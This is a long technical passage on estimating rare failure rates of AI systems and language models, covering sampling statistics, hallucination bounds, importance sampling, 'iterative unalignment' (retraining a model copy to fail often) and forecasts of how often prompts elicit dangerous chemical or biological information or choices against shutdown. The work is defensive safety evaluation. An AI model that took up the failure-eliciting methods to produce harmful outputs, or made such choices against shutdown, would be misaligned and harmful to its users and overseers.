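The 95% upper limit means that a system with a higher failure rate would pass every test less than 5% of the time. It doesn't necessarily mean that there is a 95% chance the true rate is below the limit. Nor is the limit an estimate of the true rate, which may well be zero. The 5% chance of passing by luck matters when a developer tests many systems. If 20 candidates all fail on 0.3% of inputs, about one of them will pass 1,000 tests, and its clean record is no reason to prefer it.

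One failure in n tests raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7/n. Very rare failures are hard to observe even once. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) note in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that a failure with probability p turns up about once in 1/p ordinary runs. Developers therefore need other ways to estimate such rates.

### A rare kind of input

Now suppose that one kind of input makes up 1 in 100,000 of a system's traffic. The system fails on half of these inputs and on nothing else, so its overall failure rate is 1 in 200,000. The chance that 10,000 random tests reveal at least one failure is

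1 − (1 − 1/200,000)^10,000 ≈ 4.9%

About 90% of such samples would contain no inputs of the rare kind. A tester who found no failures would correctly report an upper limit of 0.03% on the failure rate, since the true rate is 0.0005%. But the limit applies to the average over all traffic, so it doesn't rule out the system failing on every input of the rare kind. At ten million requests a day, the true rate would produce about 50 failures daily.

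A tester who knows about the rare kind of input can write examples of it directly. Ten of them would reveal a failure 99.9% of the time. Even if the system failed on only a tenth of such inputs, 30 tests would reveal a failure about 96% of the time. Random sampling would take about 600,000 tests to have a 95% chance of finding the original fault. The difficulty is knowing that the kind exists, which is why vocabulary sweeps and directed searches are worth doing.

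### Combining results by kind

Once a tester has a list of kinds, the overall failure rate is a weighted average:

failure rate = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

where w is a kind's share of traffic and f is the failure rate on it. The tester can work out an upper limit for each f and add up the results. With three kinds, each limit has to be a little stricter so that all three hold together with 95% confidence. For a kind with no failures, this means about 4.1/n instead of 3/n. Here is an invented example.

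| Kind of input | Share of traffic | Tests | Failures | Upper limit | Share × limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 95% | 3,000 | 0 | 0.14% | 0.130% |
| Programming | 4.999% | 1,000 | 0 | 0.41% | 0.020% |
| Text with unusual usernames | 0.001% | 40 | 20 | 68% | 0.0007% |
| All traffic | 100% | 4,040 | 20 | | 0.15% |

A random sample of 4,040 inputs with no failures would have put the upper limit on the overall failure rate lower, at about 0.07%. So testing each kind of input separately doesn't necessarily tighten the overall limit, but it does reveal the 50% failure rate in the third row, which hardly affects the total.

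It also lets other users calculate their own risk from the same tests, by weighting the results to match their mix of inputs. If usernames like these made up 10% of a company's inputs, the system would fail on about 5% of that company's requests. The estimate holds as long as the company's usernames resemble the ones in the test.

Each kind of input missing from the tester's list adds to the overall failure rate its share of traffic multiplied by its own failure rate, which is unmeasured and could be as high as 100%. If the missing kinds make up 1% of traffic, the overall failure rate could be a percentage point higher than the tester calculated, and more clean tests on the listed kinds would not change this. The tester therefore needs a rough estimate of how much traffic the list leaves out.

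### Estimating what the list leaves out

Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed a way to do this while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. A tester takes N random inputs from actual use, sorts them into kinds, and counts the kinds that occur exactly once. If there are N₁ of these, the Good–Turing estimate is

share of traffic in unseen kinds ≈ N₁ / N

For example, if 120 kinds occur exactly once among 10,000 inputs, about 1.2% of traffic belongs to kinds that are absent from the sample.

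The estimate works because kinds that barely made it into the sample are a good guide to those that barely missed it. A kind with share p has a chance of N p (1 − p)^(N−1) of occurring exactly once. Dividing by N leaves

p (1 − p)^(N−1)

This is the kind's share of traffic multiplied by the chance that N − 1 inputs all miss it. Adding up these products over all kinds gives both the average value of N₁/N and the average unseen share after N − 1 inputs, so the two averages are equal however common or rare the individual kinds are.

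The estimate depends on how finely the tester divides the inputs into kinds. If every distinct sentence counts as its own kind, nearly all kinds occur once and the estimate is close to 100%. If all English text counts as one kind, the estimate may be zero. The division is only useful if inputs of the same kind tend to pass or fail together, and with glitch tokens a single space can change whether the system fails. The estimate also doesn't show which kinds are missing or how the system handles them.

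### Facts that occur once in training

The Good–Turing estimate can also predict errors before anyone runs a test. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) applies it to the facts in a model's training data. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the data are about people whose birthday appears only once. Then about 20% of the birthday statements in further text from the same sources should be about people whose birthdays are missing from the training data. A model that closely imitates the sources will state such birthdays just as often, but it cannot know them, so nearly all of these statements will be wrong.

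*Why Language Models Hallucinate* extends the argument to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". Its proof treats the model as a classifier that accepts an answer as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The rate at which a model generates errors is at least about twice the rate at which this classifier makes mistakes. No classifier can pick out the right birthday for a person who was absent from the data, so a model that keeps offering birthdays must often get them wrong. With at least 99% probability,

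error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question occurs exactly once with an answer, and E is the number of possible wrong answers, which is 364 for a birthday. δ measures miscalibration, roughly how much the model's use of high-probability answers differs from that in the training text. If s is 20% and δ is zero, the bound is 7.7% for a million examples and 18% for a hundred million. The usual summary, that the model's error rate must be at least 20%, is therefore an approximation for very large datasets.

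The theorem assumes that the facts follow no pattern, that each has one correct answer and one way to write it, that the training data contain no errors, and that users ask the same mix of questions as appears in the training data. Errors in the data or a different mix of questions would probably lead the model to make more mistakes, while a pattern in the facts would help it. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) notes that Kalai and Vempala distinguished arbitrary facts from systematic ones, whose truth follows from rules. For example, a model can use the rules of addition to correctly add two numbers that never appeared together in training.

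Calibration is the assumption that developers can most easily break. Ordinary training on text pushes δ towards zero, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would reduce the loss. Post-training can teach the model to abstain instead of guessing. OpenAI's summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* stresses that hallucinations (plausible false statements) are not inevitable, because models can abstain. The bound therefore applies to base models and doesn't set a minimum failure rate for a finished chatbot. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) objects that abstaining can't correct a model whose picture of the world is wrong.

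In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship on very simple models that predict each item from the one before it. They trained these models on 10,000 film facts at a time, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which is probably why the share of false statements stayed well below the share of facts seen once. In further experiments, some on larger language models, they deliberately made the models miscalibrated by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which cut false statements by up to 40%.

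One objection to the theory itself is that the original bound weakens as the training set grows, unless one also assumes that all unseen statements are equally probable on average. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, avoid this weakening without the extra assumption. They base their bound on how much probability a model gives to statements outside its training data, and conclude that more data alone can't eliminate hallucination in a model that produces new statements. But they still assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which seems reasonable for birthdays but wrong for anything a model could infer.

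Facts seen only once in training also don't explain every error. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later version of the argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out that invented references have been a prominent form of hallucination, even though books and articles tend to be mentioned many times, on personal web pages and in other articles. This doesn't contradict a lower bound on errors, but it means that repetition in training doesn't guarantee accuracy. They suggest that a neural network may store titles less well than a database does. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) offers a similar explanation, in which a model with limited memory will tend to accept many false statements even if it has seen every true one.

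The argument gives testers a good reason to expect errors on obscure facts even when a test on famous ones finds none. It doesn't apply to a model that fails to repeat a glitch token, because the prompt contains the correct answer.

### When tests are not independent

The rule of three requires independent tests and a constant probability of failure, as O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* points out. Test sets often violate the first condition because their authors write many versions of the same question. If n tests come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of r, they are worth roughly

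n / (1 + (m − 1) r)

independent tests. Suppose 1,000 tests come from 100 templates with ten versions each. If all versions of a template pass or fail together, r is 1 and the tests are worth only 100, so a clean result gives a limit of 3% instead of 0.3%. With a correlation of 0.1, they are worth 526 and the limit is about 0.6%. In the extreme case, a tester who sends one prompt 1,000 times learns its elicitation probability fairly well and nothing about other prompts.

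The second condition fails when the inputs change, as they did for the Go program KataGo once people learned the ring attack. A model can also change without notice, as Claude Opus 5 may have done within a week of users finding its fault. A limit from earlier tests may not hold once the model or its inputs have changed.

Driverless cars illustrate both problems. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out how far such cars would have to drive to prove their safety. There were about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, the cars would have to drive

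3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. A larger fleet would get there sooner, but its miles only count as separate tests if the cars fail separately.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, more than 1,500 Waymo driverless taxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. In at least 63 cases, people had to retrieve the car by hand.

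Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and the company said they successfully handled 7,000 dark signals during the power cut, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). But a car sometimes sends Waymo a request for confirmation before it proceeds. The trade publication Smart Cities Dive reports that these requests overwhelmed Waymo's ability to respond. The power cut also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

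Suppose, for illustration, that Waymo's staff could answer 50 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, with two requests a minute, no car would wait long. If a power cut raised this to 200 a minute, the queue would grow by 150 every minute, and after ten minutes 1,500 cars would be waiting. Seven thousand tests at single dark signals without a failure would not reveal this problem. They would put an upper limit of about 0.04% on the failure rate, but only for a car that meets a dark signal while the rest of the system works normally. A city-wide power cut counts as roughly one test of the shared system, however many cars are on the road.

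### Consistency on easy questions

Language models have a milder version of the same problem, in which a high score on single attempts doesn't show how failures are distributed. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. The researchers sampled six answers to every prompt.

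Their strictest measure is the probability that a model gets a whole family right when it answers each of the four prompts four times. If c of the six sampled answers to a prompt are correct, the chance that four drawn from them are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

One wrong answer in six reduces a prompt's result from 100% to 33%. The family's score is the product of the results for its four prompts. The last column of the table shows what the score would be if every answer had the same, independent chance of being right.

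| Model | Single answers correct | All 16 correct | All 16, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The top five models averaged 86% when all 16 answers had to be right, much lower than their scores on single answers but much higher than if failures were independent, because failures cluster on particular prompts. The clearest case is GPT-6.2 Astra, which got at least one of four attempts right on 97.9% of prompts and all four right on 97.5%. Its results rarely varied between attempts at the same prompt, so repeating prompts would reveal little about it. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, scored 85.4% and 60.9% on the same measures, a gap large enough to make repetition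 very informative. On average across the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts a model failed consistently and half from prompts it failed occasionally.

Failures clustered much less strongly within families. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one of the four prompts. A model that answers a question correctly every time can therefore still fail when the names are changed or the picture is rearranged. Different models also tended to fail on the same prompt. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same prompt, which had 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three combined. If a tester happened to leave that prompt out, a clean result from one model on the other three would be weaker evidence about the missing prompt than it seemed, and testing more models on those three would not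 help much.

The test concentrates on known weaknesses because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts on which at least one model from an earlier panel had failed, so these scores are not failure rates for ordinary use. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which matters little to someone who sends only text. People also did less well than the title suggests. Individual human testers, working without tools, answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, even after the researchers had removed every question that fewer than three of four testers solved. Nobody measured how often a person would get all 16 answers right.

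### What counts as a failure

All these calculations assume that someone can recognise a failure. If a judge, whether a person or a program, catches only a proportion d of the failures, the upper limit after n clean tests becomes

3 / (d n)

If the judge misses half of all failures, 1,000 tests with no recorded failures put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.6% rather than 0.3%. This assumes the judge misses failures at random. If it always misses a certain kind of error, running more tests with the same judge won't reveal it.

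Kelly and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge answers, then had a competitor's model, Claude Fable 5.2, review the ones it rejected. Only about 3% of the rejected answers might have been right, which suggests that false alarms were rare. But the review didn't cover accepted answers, so it didn't measure how many wrong answers the judge missed, which is the important number when a test finds no failures. A tester can estimate that number by mixing in answers known to be wrong and counting how many the judge catches.

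False alarms become a problem in very large tests. If a judge wrongly rejects one good answer in 1,000, three million tests on a perfect system will produce about 3,000 apparent failures. Someone has to check them all before concluding that the failure rate is below one in a million.

The tester also has to decide whether to count "I don't know" as a failure. Kalai and colleagues had GPT-5 answer 4,326 factual questions twice each and abstain when its two answers disagreed. Compared with answering once, this cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14%, but also cut correct answers from 49% to 42%. The failure rate therefore falls if only wrong answers count as failures, but rises if abstentions count too.

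## Estimating failure rates too low to observe

A test of n inputs that finds no failures can't rule out a failure rate of 3/n, and a service that answers billions of requests will fail often even at a much lower rate. Several methods published since 2025 estimate such rates from far fewer samples than it would take to see a failure. They mostly use the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens, which contain more information than a pass-or-fail result.

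A failure rate of one in a million can arise in two ways. Model A fails every time on one prompt in a million and never on the others. Model B fails in one out of a million answers to any prompt. The failure rate is the average elicitation probability over all prompts, so it is the same for both models, and testing on random prompts can't distinguish them. Sending one ordinary prompt a million times has a 63% chance of exposing a failure in model B but almost no chance of exposing one in model A, so finding rare failing prompts requires a different method from finding rare failing answers.

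### Forecasting the riskiest prompts

For rare prompts, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the elicitation probability p of each prompt in a small test set. Even if no answer fails, some prompts come closer to failure than others. The method turns each p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises without limit as p approaches 1. According to extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record values, the largest of many random values usually follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores belong to the Gumbel type, whose upper tail shrinks exponentially. For high scores, this gives a straight line:

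log(share of prompts with a score above ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. The score that one prompt in n exceeds is then

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

and p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) turns it back into a probability. (The paper prints the formula for ψ(n) with a minus sign before b, which doesn't follow from its previous line.)

Suppose a tester measures 1,000 prompts and gets a = −5.68 and b = −17.08. The last two rows of the table are forecasts.

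| Prompt | Score ψ | −log p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest in 100 | −2.20 | 9 | 0.01% |
| Riskiest in 1,000 | −1.79 | 6 | 0.25% |
| Riskiest in 10,000 | −1.39 | 4 | 1.8% |
| Riskiest in 100,000 | −0.98 | 2.67 | 6.9% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts cuts −log p by a third. If the tester had sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts, the chance of seeing a failure would have been below 1%. With one answer to each of 100,000 prompts, the same line predicts between one and two failures on average, more than half of them from prompts riskier than any of the original 1,000.

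### How accurate the forecasts are

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemicals and biological agents. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of the 19. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of them were within a factor of ten, some of the others must have missed by far more than a factor of 50. The average error fell to a factor of about 20 when the test set contained 1,000 prompts. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. Its forecasts were also too low more often (72% of the time, compared with 34%), and a forecast that is too low gives false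 reassurance.

These results mostly concern the probability of one exact sentence, which takes a single pass through the model to compute. That probability excludes other wordings of the same dangerous information. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt and looked for a keyword anywhere in the answer. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5, but this test was probably easier because so few samples can't measure elicitation probabilities much below 1 in 500.

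The method also worked for prompts that weren't attacks. The researchers gave a model 100,000 system prompts and asked it two-option questions about topics such as accepting a shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points overall, and by 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the test set had made the bad choice the more likely one.

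The line is fitted to only ten scores, so chance in the choice of test prompts can change its slope, and the tail may not become straight until beyond the riskiest prompt tested. The argument for the Gumbel type is partly an analogy with how a model's loss falls during training. Nobody has checked the forecasts on more than 1,000 times as many prompts as the test set contained, and Jones and colleagues noticed that the forecasts tended to overestimate more the further they extrapolated.

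### Importance sampling

Measuring the elicitation probability of one prompt is itself hard if only one answer in 100,000 fails. Importance sampling gets around this by sampling from a different distribution, the proposal, in which failures are common. It then corrects for the change by giving each failing answer y a weight, the ratio of its probability p(y) under the original model to its probability q(y) under the proposal:

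estimate = (sum of p(y) / q(y) over the failing answers) / N

N is the total number of samples, including the acceptable ones. Suppose a model can fail in two ways, A and B, with a combined probability of 0.005%.

| Answer | Original model | Even proposal | Weight | Lopsided proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 99.995% | 50% | – | about 50% | – |
| Failure A | 0.001% | 10% | 0.0001 | 50% | 0.00002 |
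| Failure B | 0.004% | 40% | 0.0001 | 0.0004% | 10 |

A batch of 1,000 answers from the even proposal contains about 500 failures. The estimated failure rate is 500 × 0.0001 / 1,000, or 0.005%, which matches the true rate. The typical error is about 3% of that rate. Direct sampling would need about 20 million answers to be this precise.

The lopsided proposal also produces about 500 failures, but nearly all of them are type A. The estimate is therefore 500 × 0.00002 / 1,000, or 0.001%, a fifth of the true rate. Repeated batches agree to within about 3%, so comparing them gives the tester no sign of the error. About one batch in 250 contains a type B failure, whose weight of 10 raises the estimate to about 1%, or 200 times the true rate. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all batches equals the true rate, but any single batch gives an estimate far from that rate. If the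 proposal could never produce type B failures, the average would also be too low.

The formula for the error explains the difference. Yang and colleagues split the variance, relative to the square of the true rate, into two parts:

relative variance = ((1 − h)/h + χ²/h) / N

Here h is the share of the proposal's answers that fail, and χ² measures how unevenly the proposal has amplified the different failures. χ² is zero for the even proposal and about 80,000 for the lopsided one, where the true standard deviation is nearly 13 times the failure rate. A tester can't see this in the samples, because the failures that contribute most to χ² hardly ever appear there.

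Dorman and colleagues draw samples from several proposals, biased by different amounts. When weighting each sample, they divide by a weighted average of its probabilities under those proposals. A failure that one proposal rarely produces then gets a moderate weight if another proposal covers it, but the estimate still misses failures that none of them cover.

### Iterative unalignment

A language model's answer is a long sequence of choices, so a proposal is hard to design by hand. Yang and colleagues instead retrain a copy of the model until it fails often, a method they call iterative unalignment.

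Training the proposal distribution requires a signal that works before the first failure appears. For example, if the failure is a program gaining extra permissions and deleting important data, the signal could be the probability that the program writes a delete command. Training on this signal also makes harmless delete attempts without the permissions more likely, but these only waste samples. A signal that favoured just one of several ways to delete data would be worse, because the proposal would sample the other ways too rarely.

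At each training step, a penalty limits how far the copy's next-token probabilities can move from the original's. The method strengthens the penalty when the weights in the latest batch are very uneven and relaxes it when they are even. If the penalty is too weak, the copy concentrates on a few forms of the failure and the estimates come out too low, but if it is too strong, the copy rarely fails. Yang and colleagues warn that the estimate can still be wrong when the weights in a batch are even, for the reason in the example above.

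Checking the results required events with known probabilities. Counting failures at a rate of one in a billion would take about 100 billion answers for 10% precision. Most of the experiments therefore estimated the probability that a particular token appears somewhere in an answer of up to 50 tokens. The model assigns that token a probability at every position, even when the token isn't picked. Adding up these probabilities in each ordinary answer, stopping if the token appears, and then averaging the sums gives the true rate without waiting for the event.

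The method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, with training included, on events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion. With 128 samples per estimate from GPT-2 Small, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of 16 of the true probability. Dorman and colleagues' method produced no failures in Yang and colleagues' tests on events rarer than about 1 in 100,000. But a single token is an unusually easy target, because its own probability is an ideal training signal. In preliminary experiments, the error grew when the signal matched the event less well.

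### Weighted ensembles

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from physics that samples only from the original model, without a proposal, but allocates more of the samples to answers that look as if they might fail.

Suppose the model has begun 100 answers, each with a weight of 1%. At a checkpoint, 98 look ordinary and two look risky, meaning they might lead to a failure. The method redraws each group to contain 50 answers, copying some and dropping others. Each group keeps its total weight, so the ordinary answers now weigh 1.96% each and the risky ones 0.04%. The model then continues all 100. If five of the risky answers end in failure and no ordinary ones do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.04%, or 0.2%. With several checkpoints, the weights can become very small.

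The estimate is unbiased however the method sorts the answers, but it varies more between runs when the sorting is poor. The early text of an answer may show no sign of failure, so Liu and colleagues first group answers by the model's hidden states and later switch to a program that scores the text for failure. They tested this on a small story-writing model with a prompt that led to a toxic story about 1.24 times in 100,000. Each run used 14,336 samples. Twisted SMC and LMTailRisk are earlier methods that learn a proposal. The first row of the table is calculated from the formula for direct sampling.

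| Method | Average estimate, per 100,000 | Standard deviation between runs | Runs that returned zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling (calculated) | 1.24 | 2.9 | 84% |
| Twisted SMC | 1.37 | 4.3 | 12.5% |
| LMTailRisk | 1.67 | 3.7 | 10.9% |
| Ensemble, random groups | 2.14 | 7.0 | 91.2% |
| Ensemble, failure score only | 1.86 | 4.8 | 5.9% |
| Ensemble, hidden states then score | 1.29 | 2.0 | 2.9% |

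Only the last method's estimates varied less than those from direct sampling, and the gain was modest, about the same as doubling the number of samples. Its row also shows the best of several versions. The other methods, except the ensemble with random groups, still had one advantage over direct sampling, which was that they returned zero much less often. The differences between the average estimates mean little, because the reference rate is based on about 13 toxic stories in a million.

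Liu and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests with failure rates between 0.25% and 3.8%. In the three categories they highlight, their method's estimates were closer to the reference rates than those of either proposal method. At the two higher rates, however, its estimates varied between runs at least as much as those from direct sampling would have, so it seems to offer little when failures are this common.

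A weighted ensemble has a clearer advantage if the definition of failure changes later. In one experiment, the researchers lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling and reused the old samples. More stories now counted as failures. The two proposal methods had concentrated on the original failures and underestimated the new rate by about 60%. The ensembles that used hidden states were within about 2% of the new rate.

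### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks one very unlikely event into a series of fairly likely steps. If L₁, L₂, … are rising thresholds on some score that ends in failure,

P(failure) = P(reach L₁) × P(reach L₂, having reached L₁) × …

With thresholds that 40% of the samples pass each time, a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 steps.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies this to rare prompts. It estimates the probability that a random prompt makes a model pick a particular token, when the model always picks the most probable one. The score is the gap between that particular token's logit and the highest logit among the others.

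Text is hard to change gradually, so the method works with the numbers in the model's final layer. It records them for 65,536 random prompts, fits a probability distribution to them, and starts with 2,000 of the recorded states. At each step it keeps the 40% with the highest scores, which sets a threshold, and copies them until there are 2,000 again. It then moves every copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that would take the copy below the threshold. The final estimate is the product of the shares that passed the threshold at each step.

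The method avoids searching through possible prompts, but its estimate depends on how well the fitted distribution describes the extremes. It may also reach internal states that no actual text produces. The tests used models with one to four layers, so it is unclear how well the method works on large models.

### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

Developers who have copies of a model from before and after a round of training can use amplification to estimate a failure rate as well as to find failures. Reichherzer and colleagues' method, Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE), extrapolates from an amplified model in which the failure is common. In their notation, α = 0 is the original model, α = −1 is the trained model, and increasing α moves away from the trained model.

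ALE first needs a value for α. If α is too small, there are no failures to count, and if it is too large, nearly every answer fails and the failure rate stops changing with α. To avoid the work of labelling answers at many settings, ALE samples 128 unlabelled answers at each one and measures how far the amplified probabilities have moved from the original ones. This distance levels off when almost every answer fails, so ALE uses a setting below that point. For the model that compares secret codes, this gave α = 4.5, the upper end of the range the researchers had picked by eye.

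The failure rate at that setting was 12.1%. To extrapolate, ALE needs the slope s of the logarithm of the failure rate. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing answers, so s is the average rate at which the log-probability of a failing answer rises with α. The program can calculate this for each sampled failure from token probabilities it already has. The estimate at another setting β is

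rate at β = rate at α × exp(s (β − α))

If the slope s were 1.8, the original model would fail about 3.7 times in 100,000 and the trained model about 0.6 times. An s of 1.6 would triple the trained model's rate, so small errors in the slope matter. The formula also assumes that the slope stays the same down to the rates being estimated.

ALE makes a second estimate from the same failures by importance sampling, using the amplified model as the proposal distribution. Unlike extrapolation, this does not assume a constant slope, but it can miss forms of failure that amplification doesn't reproduce. Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation for short pieces of code, where the failure takes a single form, but extrapolation avoided large errors on longer functions, where failures take several forms. A wide gap between the two estimates would be a reason to distrust both.

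In 37 of 41 test cases, ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. ALE needed at most about 1,000 labelled answers to estimate rates as low as about 1 in 100,000, which can take hundreds of thousands of labelled answers to measure directly.

The four methods from 2026 differ most in what a tester needs to use them. Their accuracy figures come from different events and models, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

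| Method | Samples from | What the tester needs | Lowest rates tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative unalignment | a retrained copy | weights and a training signal | 1 in a billion |
| Weighted ensemble | the original model | a failure score, and preferably hidden states | about 1 in 80,000 in the test above |
| Multilevel splitting | a fitted distribution of internal states | final-layer states | 1 in a billion |
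| ALE | a blend of two versions | token probabilities from both versions | about 1 in 100,000 |

### Scoring an estimate of a tiny probability

Comparing these methods requires a penalty for wrong estimates, but the usual penalties work poorly when the true failure rate is very low. The table shows four penalties for a true rate of one in a million.

| Estimate | Squared error | Squared error of log₁₀ | Itakura–Saito | Shifted-power, α = 1.5 |
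|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times too high | 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Ten times too low | 8.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 1 | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| Zero | 1.0 × 10⁻¹² | infinite | infinite | about 1,065 |

Under squared error, an estimate of zero is penalized about as much as one that is ten times too low, and far less than one that is ten times too high. A method that always reported zero would therefore score very well, although a developer relying on it would conclude that a failure can't happen when it will happen a thousand times in a billion requests. The logarithmic and Itakura–Saito penalties are too harsh on zeros, because a single one makes a method's average penalty infinite, however good its other estimates are. Searches over prompts often return zero for the rarest events.

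Earlier work got around this by adjusting each method's estimates before scoring them. But the adjustment uses the true rates, which nobody has in practice. Parulekar and Liu propose the shifted-power penalty in the last column instead. For a true rate r, it is

r^(α−2) × ∫ |t − r| / (t + ε)^α dt

with the integral taken between the estimate and r. The small number ε keeps the penalty finite at zero. Raising α above 1.5 makes underestimates cost more than overestimates by the same factor, and the term in front of the integral makes the penalty depend mainly on the ratio between estimate and truth. (This α has nothing to do with amplification.)

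The penalty for reporting zero is now finite, but its size depends on the choice of α and ε. With the ε used in the table, it falls from 1,065 to about 30 when the true rate is one in a billion. With α = 2 and the ε that Parulekar and Liu chose for it, about a tenth of the table's value, the penalty is about three million when the true rate is one in a million. They report that the ranking of the methods in their tests stayed the same when they varied ε over four orders of magnitude.

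The ranking of the methods changed with α. At α = 1.5, the splitting method beat an older one, QLD, on two of three models and roughly tied on the third. At α = 2, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. Someone checking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer QLD's overestimates, but they might not suit someone who has to investigate every alarm.

Yang and colleagues object to another common measure, the squared error relative to the true rate. An underestimate scores at most 1, while an estimate ten times too high scores 81. A method that is exactly right in 49 runs out of 50 and ten times too high in the other therefore averages 1.62, worse than the score of 1 for always reporting zero. They instead report how many orders of magnitude contain 95% of the errors.

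The "true" rates can be uncertain too. Parulekar and Liu took theirs from an earlier benchmark that used about 4.3 billion random prompts. An event with a probability of one in a billion happens only about four times in that many prompts, so the standard error of its measured rate is nearly 50% of the rate itself.

### Inputs outside the population

Each of these estimates applies to a particular source of inputs. Iterative unalignment and weighted ensembles use a single prompt, and ALE uses the prompts the tester supplies. Parulekar and Liu used artificial prompts made of independently chosen tokens. Jones and colleagues assume that future prompts will come from the same population as the test set, but note that attackers may change their prompts in response to the model.

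If a kind of prompt that often causes failures makes up 1 in 100,000 of the population, a test set of 1,000 prompts will almost certainly contain no such prompts. The ten highest scores then all come from ordinary prompts, and the line in the earlier example would still give a forecast of 6.9% for the riskiest prompt in 100,000. A much larger test set would correct this. But if people start sending such prompts only after the test, no sample of earlier prompts, however large, will contain them.

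Once someone supplies an example of such a prompt, importance sampling or a weighted ensemble can estimate how often the model fails on it. How often people will send it depends on the users and can't be calculated from the model's probabilities.

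## Repairing the fault and testing again

A developer can deal with glitch tokens before training by changing the tokeniser, or after training by changing the model or the tokens it receives. A repair made after training has to avoid breaking tokens that already work, which is hard because working tokens outnumber glitch tokens at least four to one, even by the broad GlitchQuiz definition.

### Before training

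Faults are easiest to fix before the main training run. Land and Bartolo recommend matching the tokeniser's training data and text processing to the model's, and processing live input in the same way. Carriage returns and special markers typed as ordinary text need particular care. Land and Bartolo also suggest looking for under-trained tokens after a small test run, when the tokeniser is still easy to replace.

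Matching the data does not remove the merge fragments. *BPE Gets Picky* (2024) describes a version of byte-pair encoding that drops a fragment once it becomes useless, such as "entucky" once "Kentucky" is a token, and uses its slot in the vocabulary for another token. A different training algorithm, such as Coupled Adam, can change how a model treats rare tokens, but the model still can't learn a token that never occurs in its training data.

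### Removing fragments from a finished tokeniser

LiteToken, the method of Sun and colleagues, removes fragments without retraining the tokeniser or the model. It tokenises the text as usual, then splits any fragment in the result by undoing the merges that built it. It then merges the pieces again without using any fragments.

| Word | Usual tokens | After splitting | After merging again |
|---|---|---|---|
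| " corruptions" | " cor" + "ruptions" | " cor" + "ru" + "ption" + "s" | " corruption" + "s" |
| " democratically" | " democr" + "atically" | " dem" + "oc" + "r" + "atic" + "ally" | " democratic" + "ally" |

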